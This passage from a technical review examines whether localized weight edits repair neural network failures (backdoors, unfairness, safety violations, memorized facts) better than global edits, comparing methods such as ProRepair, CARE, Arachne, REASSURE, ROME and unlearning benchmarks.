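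Both inputs are 1 at F, so gradient descent changes the two weights into each neuron by the same amount. The weights into h1 go from 1 and 0 to 1.25 and 0.25, and those into h2 go from 1 and 2 to 0.75 and 1.75. The margin becomes 0.5 at F, 3.5 at P and −1.25 at Q. Training moves the features towards the centre of the box because the distance to its surface is almost zero just before they enter, and the gradient becomes too weak to move them inside.

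For a continuous region, ProRepair repairs the worst failing inputs it can find, checks the whole region with a verifier, and splits any part that fails. In one test of a safety property, it repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks. APRNN repaired eight, although it started with the region already divided into more than 500 parts. ProRepair took 1 to 21 seconds per network, and APRNN's successful repairs took 20 to 26. This is strong evidence that ProRepair's repairs succeed, but Ma and colleagues could not measure how much accuracy the networks lost because the training and test data are not public.

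On a digit classifier with a 16-dimensional region, APRNN lowered the classifier's accuracy by up to 20 percentage points and failed in 2 of 20 attempts. ProRepair barely changed the accuracy and took less than a second. On a classifier of small colour photographs, ProRepair repaired 41 of 50 regions with 160 dimensions each, whereas APRNN could not handle more than nine dimensions. ProRepair is limited instead by how tight its bounds are. When it used simple interval bounds instead of linear relaxation, it repaired none of the 160-dimensional regions.

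### The argument against repairing late layers

Ma and colleagues argue against making large changes to late layers. The last part of a network divides the feature space into regions, one for each answer. Changing it moves the borders between these regions for every input, including those the network already classifies correctly. In one backdoor repair, APRNN left the features unchanged but lost nearly 40 percentage points of accuracy, while ProRepair changed the features, kept the borders and lost 1.5 points.

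Their tests on corrupted digits support this on a smaller scale. The table gives averages over 15 kinds of corruption for a network with six layers of 100 neurons, after it was repaired using 100 failing images of each kind.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on other corrupted digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 96.3% | 75.3% | – |
| ProRepair | 95.6% | 88.1% | 1.6 s |
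| PRDNN | 93.8% | 76.7% | 5.1 s |
| APRNN | 93.4% | 80.3% | 99.8 s |

The argument has a gap because changing the early layers moves the features of every input, so answers can change even when the borders don't. In the small network, the ProRepair edit above reverses the answer on 39% of the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1. Each of the six single-weight repairs in the first section, including the two in the output layer, reversed it on between 27% and 35% of the square. Part of the difference comes from using a target margin of 0.5 for the ProRepair edit instead of one just above zero.

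The methods in these experiments also differ greatly in how many weights they could change. ProRepair can change everything except the last one or two activation layers and the weights after them. In the large image networks, PRDNN and APRNN could change only part of one layer, 200 rows of weights in ResNet18 and 400 in the VGG networks, because repairing a whole layer needed too much memory. Limiting a repair to so few weights may require large changes, whichever layer the weights are in. ProRepair's success could therefore come from having more weights to change, from gradient training or from the position of the layers.

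Late edits did not always reduce accuracy more than earlier ones. In one ResNet18 with a backdoor, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 93.6% to 92.9% with APRNN and to 90.5% with ProRepair. ProRepair generalized better, correctly classifying 90% of new images containing the trigger, compared with 30% for APRNN. In a VGG11 that recognizes traffic signs, however, APRNN reduced accuracy from about 98% to between 5% and 20%, depending on the attack, while ProRepair kept it above 96%.

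PRoViT's results are the clearest counterexample, because thousands of repairs in the last layer of a Transformer barely reduced its accuracy. But Ma and colleagues did not test Transformers, and PRoViT repaired lists of images rather than continuous regions or backdoors. A direct test of the argument would use the same algorithm to change an early site and a late site with the same number of weights, then measure the damage on the same inputs.

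## Do localized edits repair more and break less than global ones?

Repair methods differ in which weights they change and how they change them, so an experiment to measure the effect of the repair site alone has to keep the search algorithm, data and computing time the same. Sun and colleagues came close to this with CARE, their causal method.

### One search on four repair sites

Sun and colleagues made 12 repairs at each of four sites: the neurons with the highest causal scores, the same number with the highest gradients, the same number chosen at random, and every weight in the network. The table shows their average results. Improvement is the percentage by which a repair reduced the gap between groups, the success rate of a backdoor, or the rate of safety violations.

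| Repair site | Fairness: improvement | Fairness: accuracy lost (points) | Backdoors: improvement | Backdoors: accuracy lost (points) | Safety: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scores | 61.9% | 1.5 | 99.5% | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| Gradients | 73.6% | 17.8 | 27.4% | 0.2 | 35.7% |
| Random | 73.7% | 11.8 | 6.4% | 2.3 | 24.4% |
| All weights | 67.8% | 20.1 | 36.2% | 0.4 | 74.2% |

(These are averages of the individual results. The paper's text gives different averages in three places, including 55.6% for all weights on safety.)

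For backdoors and safety, choosing what to change by causal score clearly worked best. Changing all the weights came second in both cases, ahead of changing the neurons with the highest gradients, so a localized edit in the wrong place can be worse than a global one.

On the fairness tasks, however, random neurons reduced the gap more than CARE's neurons did in four of six cases, although they lowered accuracy much more. Reducing the gap is easy if accuracy doesn't matter, because a network that gives everyone the same answer has no gap. In the network that predicts income, the all-weights repair for race removed the gap and lowered accuracy from 88% to 75%. About three quarters of the people in that dataset have incomes below the threshold, so a network that predicted a low income for everyone would also be about 75% accurate, and the search may have found a network that does this for almost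 everyone.

The experiment favoured CARE in two ways. Sun and colleagues chose α, the setting that balances keeping accuracy against repairing the defect, by looking at CARE's results, and they kept the same values for the other neuron selections. A different α might have protected accuracy better when the search used random neurons. They also stopped the all-weights search before it converged, once it had run for as long as CARE did.

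The time limit matters because a search over all the weights could in principle find any repair that a localized search can, so its best possible result is at least as good. The experiment shows that localization helps a swarm of 20 particles find a good repair quickly, but not that global edits are inherently more damaging. ProF, which changes every layer, reduced unfairness more than CARE did, with a similar loss of accuracy.

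### Top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random neurons

*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* tests whether the order of SHARPEN's neuron ranking matters by comparing changes to the top-ranked neurons with changes to the same number of bottom-ranked or random ones. Each cell gives the percentage reduction in the defect, then the percentage loss of accuracy.

| Repair | Top-ranked | Bottom-ranked | Random |
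|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 99.12 / 0.60 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.51 / 1.53 |
| Adversarial examples, same architecture | 95.00 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.66 |
| Racial unfairness in predicting income | 90.80 / 2.37 | 16.67 / 3.05 | 36.36 / 1.54 |

The top-ranked neurons were far more useful for repair than random ones, especially in the image classifiers. As in CARE's tests, random neurons were more useful for repairing fairness than for repairing the other defects.

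The paper suggests that the bottom-ranked neurons matter more for normal performance than for the defect. This fits the fairness repair, but in both image classifiers, changing the bottom-ranked neurons reduced accuracy less than changing the top-ranked ones did. The bottom-ranked neurons in those classifiers may have had little influence on either normal performance or the defect.

SHARPEN also chooses layers before neurons, so if the random neurons in its test came from the whole network, their poor performance could be partly due to their layers. The test doesn't include a repair that can change all the weights, so it shows that the ranking is useful but not that a localized edit is better than a global one.

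### What Arachne's scores add

In 2019, Sohn and colleagues tested the first version of Arachne, which ranks weights by gradient and forward impact, on deliberately undertrained image classifiers. In each of 30 runs, they tried to correct one misclassified image by changing weights in the last layer. Choosing the weights by both scores corrected the image in 63% of runs for traffic signs and 37% for small colour photographs. Choosing them by gradient alone corrected it in 33% and 23%, and choosing them at random never corrected it.

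This comparison favors Arachne because it could select several weights, while the two simpler rules selected only as many as there were failing images, here one. It is unsurprising that changing one weight at random did not help, since the last layer of the traffic-sign network has more than 176,000.

The later *Arachne* paper gave all three rules about the same number of weights, between 8 and 14 depending on the network. It tried to repair a random tenth of each network's errors and averaged the results over 30 runs.

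| Network | Selection rule | Repair rate | Break rate | Change in total correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | both scores | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
| | gradients | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| | random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Clothing | both scores | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| | gradients | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| | random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | both scores | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
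| | gradients | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| | random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

(The paper's text puts the first break rate at 0.3%, but only 3.1% fits the change in correct answers.)

Choosing weights by both scores consistently broke fewer correct answers than choosing them by gradients alone, although it repaired fewer failures in two of the three networks. Changing randomly chosen weights repaired the fewest failures and broke the fewest correct answers. In two networks it also gave the best overall total, so localization made the targeted repair more effective but did not make the edit safer. Weights that can correct many failures strongly influence the output, and changing them also affects correct answers.

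RepTran similarly repaired more and broke more than Arachne. It still had a higher repair rate when both changed the same number of weights. Ishimoto and colleagues also found that RepTran had a significantly higher repair rate than random selection in all 18 benchmarks. Despite its larger repair site, RepTran took less time than Arachne, averaging 476 seconds compared with 621. But each benchmark had only 8 to 42 targeted test images, so one image could change a repair rate by up to 12.5 percentage points. Even the largest repair site was a tiny fraction of one block's weights, so these tests don't show how a global edit would compare.

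### Retraining all the weights

Sohn and colleagues compared the 2019 version of Arachne with retraining the whole network. Both methods used the same five failing images and 200 passing ones. The table shows how many answers changed among 10,000 test images when the repair targeted each network's most common error, which was mistaking shirts for T-shirts in one and cats for dogs in the other.

| Network | Method | Corrected | Broken | Net change | Broken per corrected |
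|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Arachne | 67.0 | 88.8 | −21.8 | 1.3 |
| | retraining | 140.8 | 122.1 | +18.7 | 0.9 |
| Colour photographs | Arachne | 106.2 | 97.8 | +8.4 | 0.9 |
| | retraining | 549.0 | 452.0 | +97.0 | 0.8 |

Arachne broke fewer answers in total than retraining did, which fits Sohn and colleagues' conclusion that it is more focused and less disruptive. But it also corrected fewer answers, and it broke slightly more for each one it corrected. In the colour-photograph network, retraining corrected 200 of the cats and Arachne corrected 90.

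Arachne has an advantage when certain answers must not change. Sohn and colleagues counted a run as successful only if it corrected at least one failing image and broke none of the 200 passing ones. For the second most common error in colour photographs, retraining corrected 75% of the failing images on average and Arachne 44%, but only 20% of the retraining runs were successful, compared with 80% for Arachne. Most of the answers that Arachne's cat repair broke involved dogs or cats, whereas retraining changed answers across all ten classes.

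The networks were undertrained, so retraining could easily improve them. The later paper used fully trained networks and compared Arachne with Apricot, a method that adjusts a network's weights using copies trained on parts of the data and then retrains it. Across 15 combinations of network and error, Arachne corrected 61.3% of the targeted errors in unseen images, while Apricot corrected 10.2%. But Apricot is designed to improve overall accuracy, and Apricot's training was shortened to save time. In one network, Apricot raised test accuracy from 76.4% to 78.7%, while Arachne lowered it to 74.4%.

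As the sixth section described, retraining only the weights that Arachne had located almost never corrected the targeted errors. Arachne's success must therefore depend on its search algorithm as well as on localization.

Small side effects can also add up over repeated repairs. In 2019, Sohn and colleagues tried to repair 20 errors in a fully trained classifier, one after another, and succeeded 15 times. None of these repairs caused an error on the 200 correctly classified images used in the search. But accuracy on separate images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a loss that checking only those 200 images would have missed.

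### Do repairs carry over to unseen failures?

A repair that corrects only the inputs used to make it may have little practical value. The later *Arachne* paper split the test images in half, repaired one type of error at a time using the first half, and checked the result on the second. The repair for cats mistaken for dogs corrected 83% of these errors in the first half and 71% in the second. For shirts mistaken for T-shirts, the figures were 75% and 59%.

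For the ten most common errors in each network, the repair rate on new images averaged 88% of the original rate for colour photographs and 76% for clothing. The average for traffic signs was above 100%, but the results varied widely because most error types had fewer than 20 images. These averages exclude the errors that Arachne could not repair at all, which were 8 of the 90 error types tested across the three networks.

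Failures of a single type seem to be much easier to repair than a mixture. In the classifier for colour photographs, Arachne corrected 83% of the cats mistaken for dogs but only 10.8% of a random mixture of errors. The repair makes the network more likely to answer "cat", which probably explains why it corrects unseen cats but also causes the network to mislabel some dogs as cats.

Arachne's repair of a gender classifier shows a similar trade-off. The error rate on new images of women fell from 13.2% to 11.5%, but the rate for men rose from under 3% to 5.6%. The dataset had more than three times as many images of men, so the repair probably caused more errors than it corrected. Retraining can also fix new failures, and in the 2019 comparison it corrected more unseen errors than Arachne did.

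### Which correct answers break?

Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks* (2023), tried to predict the effects of a repair from the original network's output. They applied Arachne to the three most common errors in each of three image classifiers, which gave nine repaired networks. For every image, they recorded four numbers from the original network:

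- the entropy of its prediction, which is high when it spreads probability over many classes
- the gap between its two highest class probabilities
- the probability it gave to the correct class
- its loss

Simple classifiers then learned to predict from these numbers which correct answers the repair would break and which wrong ones it would correct. The average AUROC was 0.931 for broken answers and 0.768 for corrected ones. The repair tended to break answers the network had given with low confidence, while errors made with high confidence were hard to repair.

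The small network from the first section behaves similarly. Lowering the output weight on h2 from 1 to 0.6 corrects F, which has a margin of −1, but an input at (1, 3), which has a margin of −5, stays in class B. Correct answers with margins close to zero are also the easiest to reverse.

These predictions used no information about which weights Arachne had changed, so how close an input is to the decision boundary seems to explain much of the damage from localized edits. But all the repairs came from Arachne, and the images used to test the predictors came from the same nine networks as those used to train them, so it is unclear whether the predictors would work for another network or repair method.

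The scores also come from a sample in which half of the answers broke, whereas in practice Arachne usually breaks a few percent or less. The best predictor flagged 92% of the broken answers, but it also flagged about 15% of the others. If a repair broke 100 of 10,000 correct answers, the predictor would flag about 1,600, only 92 of them correctly. The predictor could help choose which inputs to check after a repair, but it could not reliably identify the ones that will break.

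### Few changed weights or few changed outputs

In the previous experiments, an edit is local if it changes few weights. Fu and Li's patch networks, described in the first section, instead limit the inputs on which the outputs change. Their method, REASSURE, fits each patch to the linear region that contains the failing input.

The first part is a linear correction to the output. A linear program finds the correction that makes every output in the region meet the requirement while keeping the correction's largest value there as small as possible. The program is reformulated to avoid listing the region's corners, since there can be very many.

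The second part, the support network, switches the correction off outside the region. It uses the linear inequalities that define the region. For each inequality, let s be the distance by which an input satisfies it, on the inequality's own scale, with s negative if the input violates it. The support network computes

```
g(s) = ReLU(γ·s + 1) − ReLU(γ·s)
```

With γ = 10, g is 1 when s is zero or positive, 0.5 when s is −0.05, and 0 when s is −0.1 or lower. The network combines these values so that the full correction applies only where every inequality holds. A larger γ makes the correction fade over a shorter distance. The correction cannot stop instantly at the border, because the repaired network would then be discontinuous.

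Fu and Li prove that a neighbouring region that met the requirement before the repair still meets it afterwards. This guarantee also addresses a problem with repeated weight edits, where a new repair can undo an earlier one.

However, the patch affects the whole region it covers, which can be large. In the small network, both hidden neurons are on throughout the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1, except along its left edge. To repair F, REASSURE would require class A across this region, which would reverse the answer on 75% of the square. The six single-weight repairs from the first section reversed it on only 27% to 35%. Large image networks usually have much smaller regions, so a patch there would affect few inputs but also correct few unseen failures.

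Changing many weights can also have no effect on the outputs. In the small network, doubling the weights into the two hidden neurons and halving the two output weights changes all five nonzero weights but none of the outputs. A repair method meant to limit side effects therefore has to measure changes in the outputs directly.

### What comparisons between whole methods can show

Most published comparisons test complete methods against each other. They can help someone choose a method for a similar task, but they cannot show whether localization caused any difference in results.

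The SHARPEN paper includes two methods, SAU and PIAT, that train the network without first locating faulty neurons. Against one backdoor in a 13-layer image classifier, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 98.1% and accuracy by 0.8%, while SAU reduced them by 52.7% and 19.8%. Against another backdoor in a 16-layer classifier, SAU reduced the attack's success by 96.3% and raised accuracy by 6.6%, while SHARPEN reduced the attack's success by 88.9% and lowered accuracy by 2.0%. The two methods did not have the same information, because SHARPEN used a clean earlier version of each network to locate the backdoor.

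PIAT trains networks to resist adversarial examples. In one classifier, it reduced the success of these examples by 82.4% without losing accuracy. SHARPEN reduced it by 95.0%, but accuracy fell by 0.7%.

The paper's combined score subtracts the loss of accuracy from the reduction in the defect, so it can rank a badly damaged network above an unrepaired one. An unrepaired network scores 0. The AI-Lancet method removed one backdoor completely but reduced accuracy by 71.6%, so it scored 28. Few users would prefer that network to the original, so a comparison should report repair success and damage separately.

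Results for the same method can also differ greatly between papers. In Sun and colleagues' tests, CARE almost completely removed the backdoors from three image classifiers with little or no loss of accuracy. In the SHARPEN paper's tests, CARE removed most of one backdoor from the 13-layer classifier but reduced its accuracy by 13.4%, and it barely worked on the 16-layer classifier. The networks, attacks and search conditions were different, so neither set of results shows how well causal localization works in general.

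Running every method on the same networks and data, as You and colleagues did, removes some of these differences. But the methods may need different settings, and developers probably tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with.

A fair comparison of localized and global edits would use the same optimizer and data for both, tune the settings separately for each, and run each search until it stopped improving. It would then measure repair rate and break rate on new inputs. CARE's experiment comes closest, but it reused settings chosen for CARE and stopped the global search early.

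## Do localization scores find the true source of a failure?

A high localization score could mean that a weight caused a failure, that changing it could repair the failure, or that it is the best place to make the repair. One of these claims can be true without the others. In the small network, the weight from x2 to h1 does not contribute to the failure at F, but raising it repairs F. If the input (−1, 1) belongs in class A, the output weight on h2 causes the wrong answer for that input, but every value that corrects the answer breaks Q.

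A successful repair shows only that changing the chosen weights works. Researchers need a failure with a known origin to show that those weights caused it, and they have to try similar edits elsewhere to show that those weights are the best place to make the change.

### Finding a fault that someone planted

Nobody knows which weights are responsible for an ordinary misclassification, so *Arachne* tests its ranking on planted faults. Sohn and colleagues chose a random weight from those with an above-average gradient. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to it until at least 0.1% of the network's answers on the test images changed, from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They then ranked all the weights and repeated the test 30 times for each network.

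They measured success by ROC-AUC, another name for the AUROC in the third section. In this test, ROC-AUC is the share of the other weights that rank below the planted one. The table shows the averages.

| Network | Answers changed by the fault | Gradient and forward impact | Gradient only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 0.61% | 0.9947 | 0.9880 | 0.4810 |
| Clothing | 0.17% | 0.9945 | 0.9237 | 0.4726 |
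| Traffic signs | 4.94% | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.4774 |

Both scores clearly help locate the planted weight, but in a large network, many weights can rank above it even when the ROC-AUC is high. The clothing network has 79,400 weights, so a ROC-AUC of 0.9945 means that about 440 ranked above the planted one on average, and 0.9237 means about 6,060. Arachne changes fewer than eight weights in this network on average, so the weights it changed may often not have included the planted one. The average ranks don't show how often this happened, because a few bad runs could account for most of the average.

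Sohn and colleagues also planted the faults in a way that made them easier to find. They altered only weights with above-average gradients. If 30% of the weights meet that condition, a method that ranked those weights first, in random order, would already score 0.85. The noise was also large compared with trained weights, which are usually much smaller than 1. It probably left the altered weight unusually large, which raises its forward impact.

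A learned failure is probably harder to trace than a planted one. Sohn and colleagues expect several weights to cause such failures jointly, each with a smaller effect than a planted fault. Vares and Johnson attribute wrong predictions to a combination of the network's structure, the input data and interactions among neurons. Sohn and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that adding forward impact helped most in finding planted faults in the clothing network, where those faults had the smallest effect. But as the previous section showed, choosing weights by gradient alone corrected slightly more of that network's natural errors than using gradient and forward impact together.

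### Planting knowledge in a language model

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information instead of an error and spread it over many weights to test unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. They chose the weights before training the model on the information, because checking one localization method against another would have shown only whether the two agreed.

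One experiment continued the training of language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using the personal details of 1,200 fictional people divided into six groups. Text about a group could change only that group's own 5% of the eligible weights, chosen individually at random. Ordinary text could change any weight. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

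Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by calculating a ROC-AUC from the weights it changed. A score of 1 means the method changed every weight holding the unwanted information more than any other weight. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. A comparison method that was given the right weights scored 0.915. The two methods suppressed the information almost equally well, so a method can stop a model from giving an answer without finding where training stored it.

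The low scores are weaker evidence about localization itself, because the test measures which weights a method changed, not how it ranked them. Two of the methods edit whole components, so they could not have picked out scattered individual weights even with good localization. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within those components, but the scores were no higher. Natural training may not scatter knowledge this way, and the researchers acknowledge that memories in an ordinary model may not be very localized.

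*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who tested localization methods using planted locations and by deleting the neurons the methods located. The methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorized text. But removing those neurons often affected other memorized texts too, so even a neuron that does contribute can be a bad place to edit.

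### Rankings that change when the network's behaviour does not

Two networks that give the same output for every input have the same failures. A score meant to identify the source of a failure should therefore give both the same ranking, but gradients can give them different rankings.

For any number z, ReLU(4z) equals 4·ReLU(z). Multiplying the weights into h1 by 4 and dividing its output weight by 4 therefore leaves the small network's output unchanged:

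```
h1 = ReLU(4·x1 + 0·x2)
h2 = ReLU(1·x1 + 2·x2)
m  = 0.5·h1 − 1·h2
```

At F, h1 is 4 instead of 1, but m is still −1. The table shows the gradients of m at F, ignoring signs.

| Weight | Gradient, original | Gradient, rescaled | Weight × gradient, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| h2 to output | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h1 to output | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| x1 to h1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x2 to h1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| x2 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
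| x1 to h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling changes the top-ranked weight by gradient from the output weight on h2 to the output weight on h1. The product of weight and gradient stays the same, because rescaling multiplies one and divides the other by the same number. This product ranks weights by the percentage change they need. In both versions, the output weight on h2 has to fall by a third and the one on h1 has to rise by half.

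Like forward impact, the product is always zero for a weight of zero. Its sign also matters. The product is −3 for the output weight on h2 and +2 for the weight from x1 to h1. The second weight pushes F towards the right answer, but ranking by size alone treats both as suspects.

Arachne's forward impact also depends on the scaling, because one of its factors is the gradient with respect to the receiving neuron's output. The forward impact of the weight from x1 to h1 falls from 2 to 0.5. With F as the only input, the Pareto front among the first-layer weights moves from that weight to the one from x2 to h2. Multiplying forward impact by the receiving neuron's output would remove the dependence. For an active neuron without a bias, the result is weight times gradient.

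Some neuron scores pass the test, because rescaling doesn't change whether h1 is on or what happens when its output is set to zero. But the gradient of m with respect to h1 falls from 2 to 0.5, below the 1 for h2, so Dong and colleagues' method would now change h2 first. Holding h1 at 1 also has the effect that holding it at 0.25 had in the original network.

A score that depends on how the weights are scaled can still help with repair. If a search changes weights in steps of a fixed size, each step changes the output more when the weight has a large gradient. The gradient is therefore useful for choosing which weights to change in that search and at that scaling, but it does not identify the source of the failure.

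Passing the rescaling test is only a minimum requirement. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that attribution methods, probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. A localization method likewise ranks some weight first in any network, so running it on an untrained copy would show how convincing a ranking can look when there is no learned fault to find.

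### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Research on editing facts in language models directly tests whether a located layer is the best one to change. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared an intervention method called causal tracing with the success of edits at different layers. Causal tracing works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record the probability of the correct answer. In this example, "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923.
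2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, here the Space Needle. The probability of "Seattle" fell to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original outputs of a few neighbouring layers at one position in the prompt.
4. Calculate how much of the lost probability comes back.

```
tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability)
                 / (original probability − noisy probability)
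```

A value near 1 means the restored outputs carry nearly all the information needed for the answer. Hase and colleagues restored the feed-forward blocks of five layers at a time and used the highest value across the prompt as each layer's score.

They then edited the same facts with ROME, which changes one weight matrix in a chosen feed-forward block so that the model gives a new, false answer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. They made edits at nine layers, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, had completed correctly.

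If tracing identified the best place to edit, edits at a layer should work better for facts with a high tracing effect there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

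One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The last layer alone may account for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

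The strongest positive relationship came from training the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt, which is the situation causal tracing creates. Even then, the tracing effect added only about 3 points. Results were similar with a second model, a second set of facts and a localization method that sets representations to zero.

Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A model builds up information over many layers, and an edit to one layer may override what the others contribute. Similarly, any of the six weights in the small network can repair F. On this view, causal tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact, but it doesn't show where to intervene.

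The result covers short English statements of fact and models of at most 6 billion parameters. Tracing still has some use, since it had drawn attention to the last word of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation there.

### Equally good edits at random sites

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows that the edited site was special. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. An earlier method, ITI, had selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true from false answers and shifted those activations towards the pattern for true ones.

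The 16 selected heads worked far better than 16 random ones when edited with ITI's own method. Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best edit at each site. The trained edits at the selected heads were better than ITI's and about as good as fine-tuning with no restriction on heads, but trained edits at random heads were often just as good. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of those five distinguished true from false answers especially well.

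ITI made the selected heads look special because it used the same activation data to choose the heads and to calculate the edits, so a head that distinguished the answers poorly also got a poor edit. The comparisons with random neurons in the previous section may have a similar problem. A top-ranked neuron may beat a random one because the search works better on it, and a better search might narrow the gap.

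Each single-head edit changes the output of only one head, but the strength of the change depends on all 32 heads in the same layer, so the edit is not entirely local. If the strength depended only on the edited head, such edits might work in fewer places.

The selected heads kept a small advantage in one test, where the model had to assign higher probabilities to true answers than to false ones. Wang and Veitch think these heads might play a special role in what the model "knows" rather than in what it writes, but they do not consider the evidence rigorous.

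### Edits that last

Defenders of localization can reply that these experiments measured success immediately after the edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from the later ones that extract it for an answer. Editing the later components can suppress the answer but leave the fact inside the model, where someone might extract it another way. On this account, edits to the lookup components should be more robust. Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the output, so it may not distinguish the two kinds.

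The planted details provide some support. After the unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other people and checked whether the removed details came back. The method given the right weights to edit leaked the fewest email addresses. The two methods that first choose components to edit were highly vulnerable, and the best existing method fell between them and the method given the right weights.

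This is evidence that the true location can matter even when ordinary tests show almost no difference. But the method with the known location also used a different training objective from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. For numeric details, such as phone numbers, that method was no more resistant than the best existing one.

Other results are less favourable. Boglioni and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2025), who found that successful unlearning did not depend on targeting the weights chosen by localization. Further training can also make a correct location out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines the pitfalls of static localization, which keeps using the same locations while training changes the model. Dong and colleagues ranked neurons again after every change for a similar reason.

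### Is a neuron the right unit?

Even a perfect ranking of neurons would be of limited use if each neuron responded to several unrelated features. A well-known neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Changing such a neuron to correct mistakes about cats could cause mistakes about cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the view that concepts need not match individual neurons back to 1986. That view led many researchers to study sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split activations into more interpretable parts. But Arora and colleagues found that the neurons in feed-forward blocks give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders.

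*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the early evidence. Cammarata examined a language model with 32 billion parameters and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and modern models.

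The 90% figure is approximate because, as Cammarata notes, it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. A neuron can also come to detect related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Changing such a neuron to repair the network may still have side effects, but they are more likely to involve related inputs than arbitrary ones.

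Cammarata also found that a network's architecture affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. In an image network from the early research, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Evidence from modern language models may therefore not apply to the older image classifiers that many repair papers use.

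In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can make the same contribution for unrelated facts. In a model with 8 billion parameters, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Suppressing it to correct a mistake about the program could therefore affect what the model says about the Gospel's author.

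Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can interpret them, but no single neuron holds the fact. This supports using neurons to understand a failure, but makes it less likely that one neuron is the source.

Researchers still disagree about how many neurons take part in an answer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a 35-billion-parameter model in which each word uses only some groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. In a model like this, a score that counts every small activation would mostly count activations with little effect. However, the 2.9% is an average, so the weak activations may still matter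 for the few inputs on which the model fails.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token, a word or part of a word, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In one family, Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Larger models may therefore have clearer neurons and still present a localization method with more candidates for each answer. The test did not cover whether 90% of neurons have one main job.

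The choice of text may also affect such findings. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability research is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. The inputs that call for repair are also often unusual, and a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text may behave differently on them.

The damage from an edit depends partly on how the model stores its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three unlearning algorithms tested, models that stored different knowledge more separately allowed a better balance between removing the targeted knowledge and preserving the rest. Two repairs could therefore do different amounts of damage even if localization worked equally well in both.

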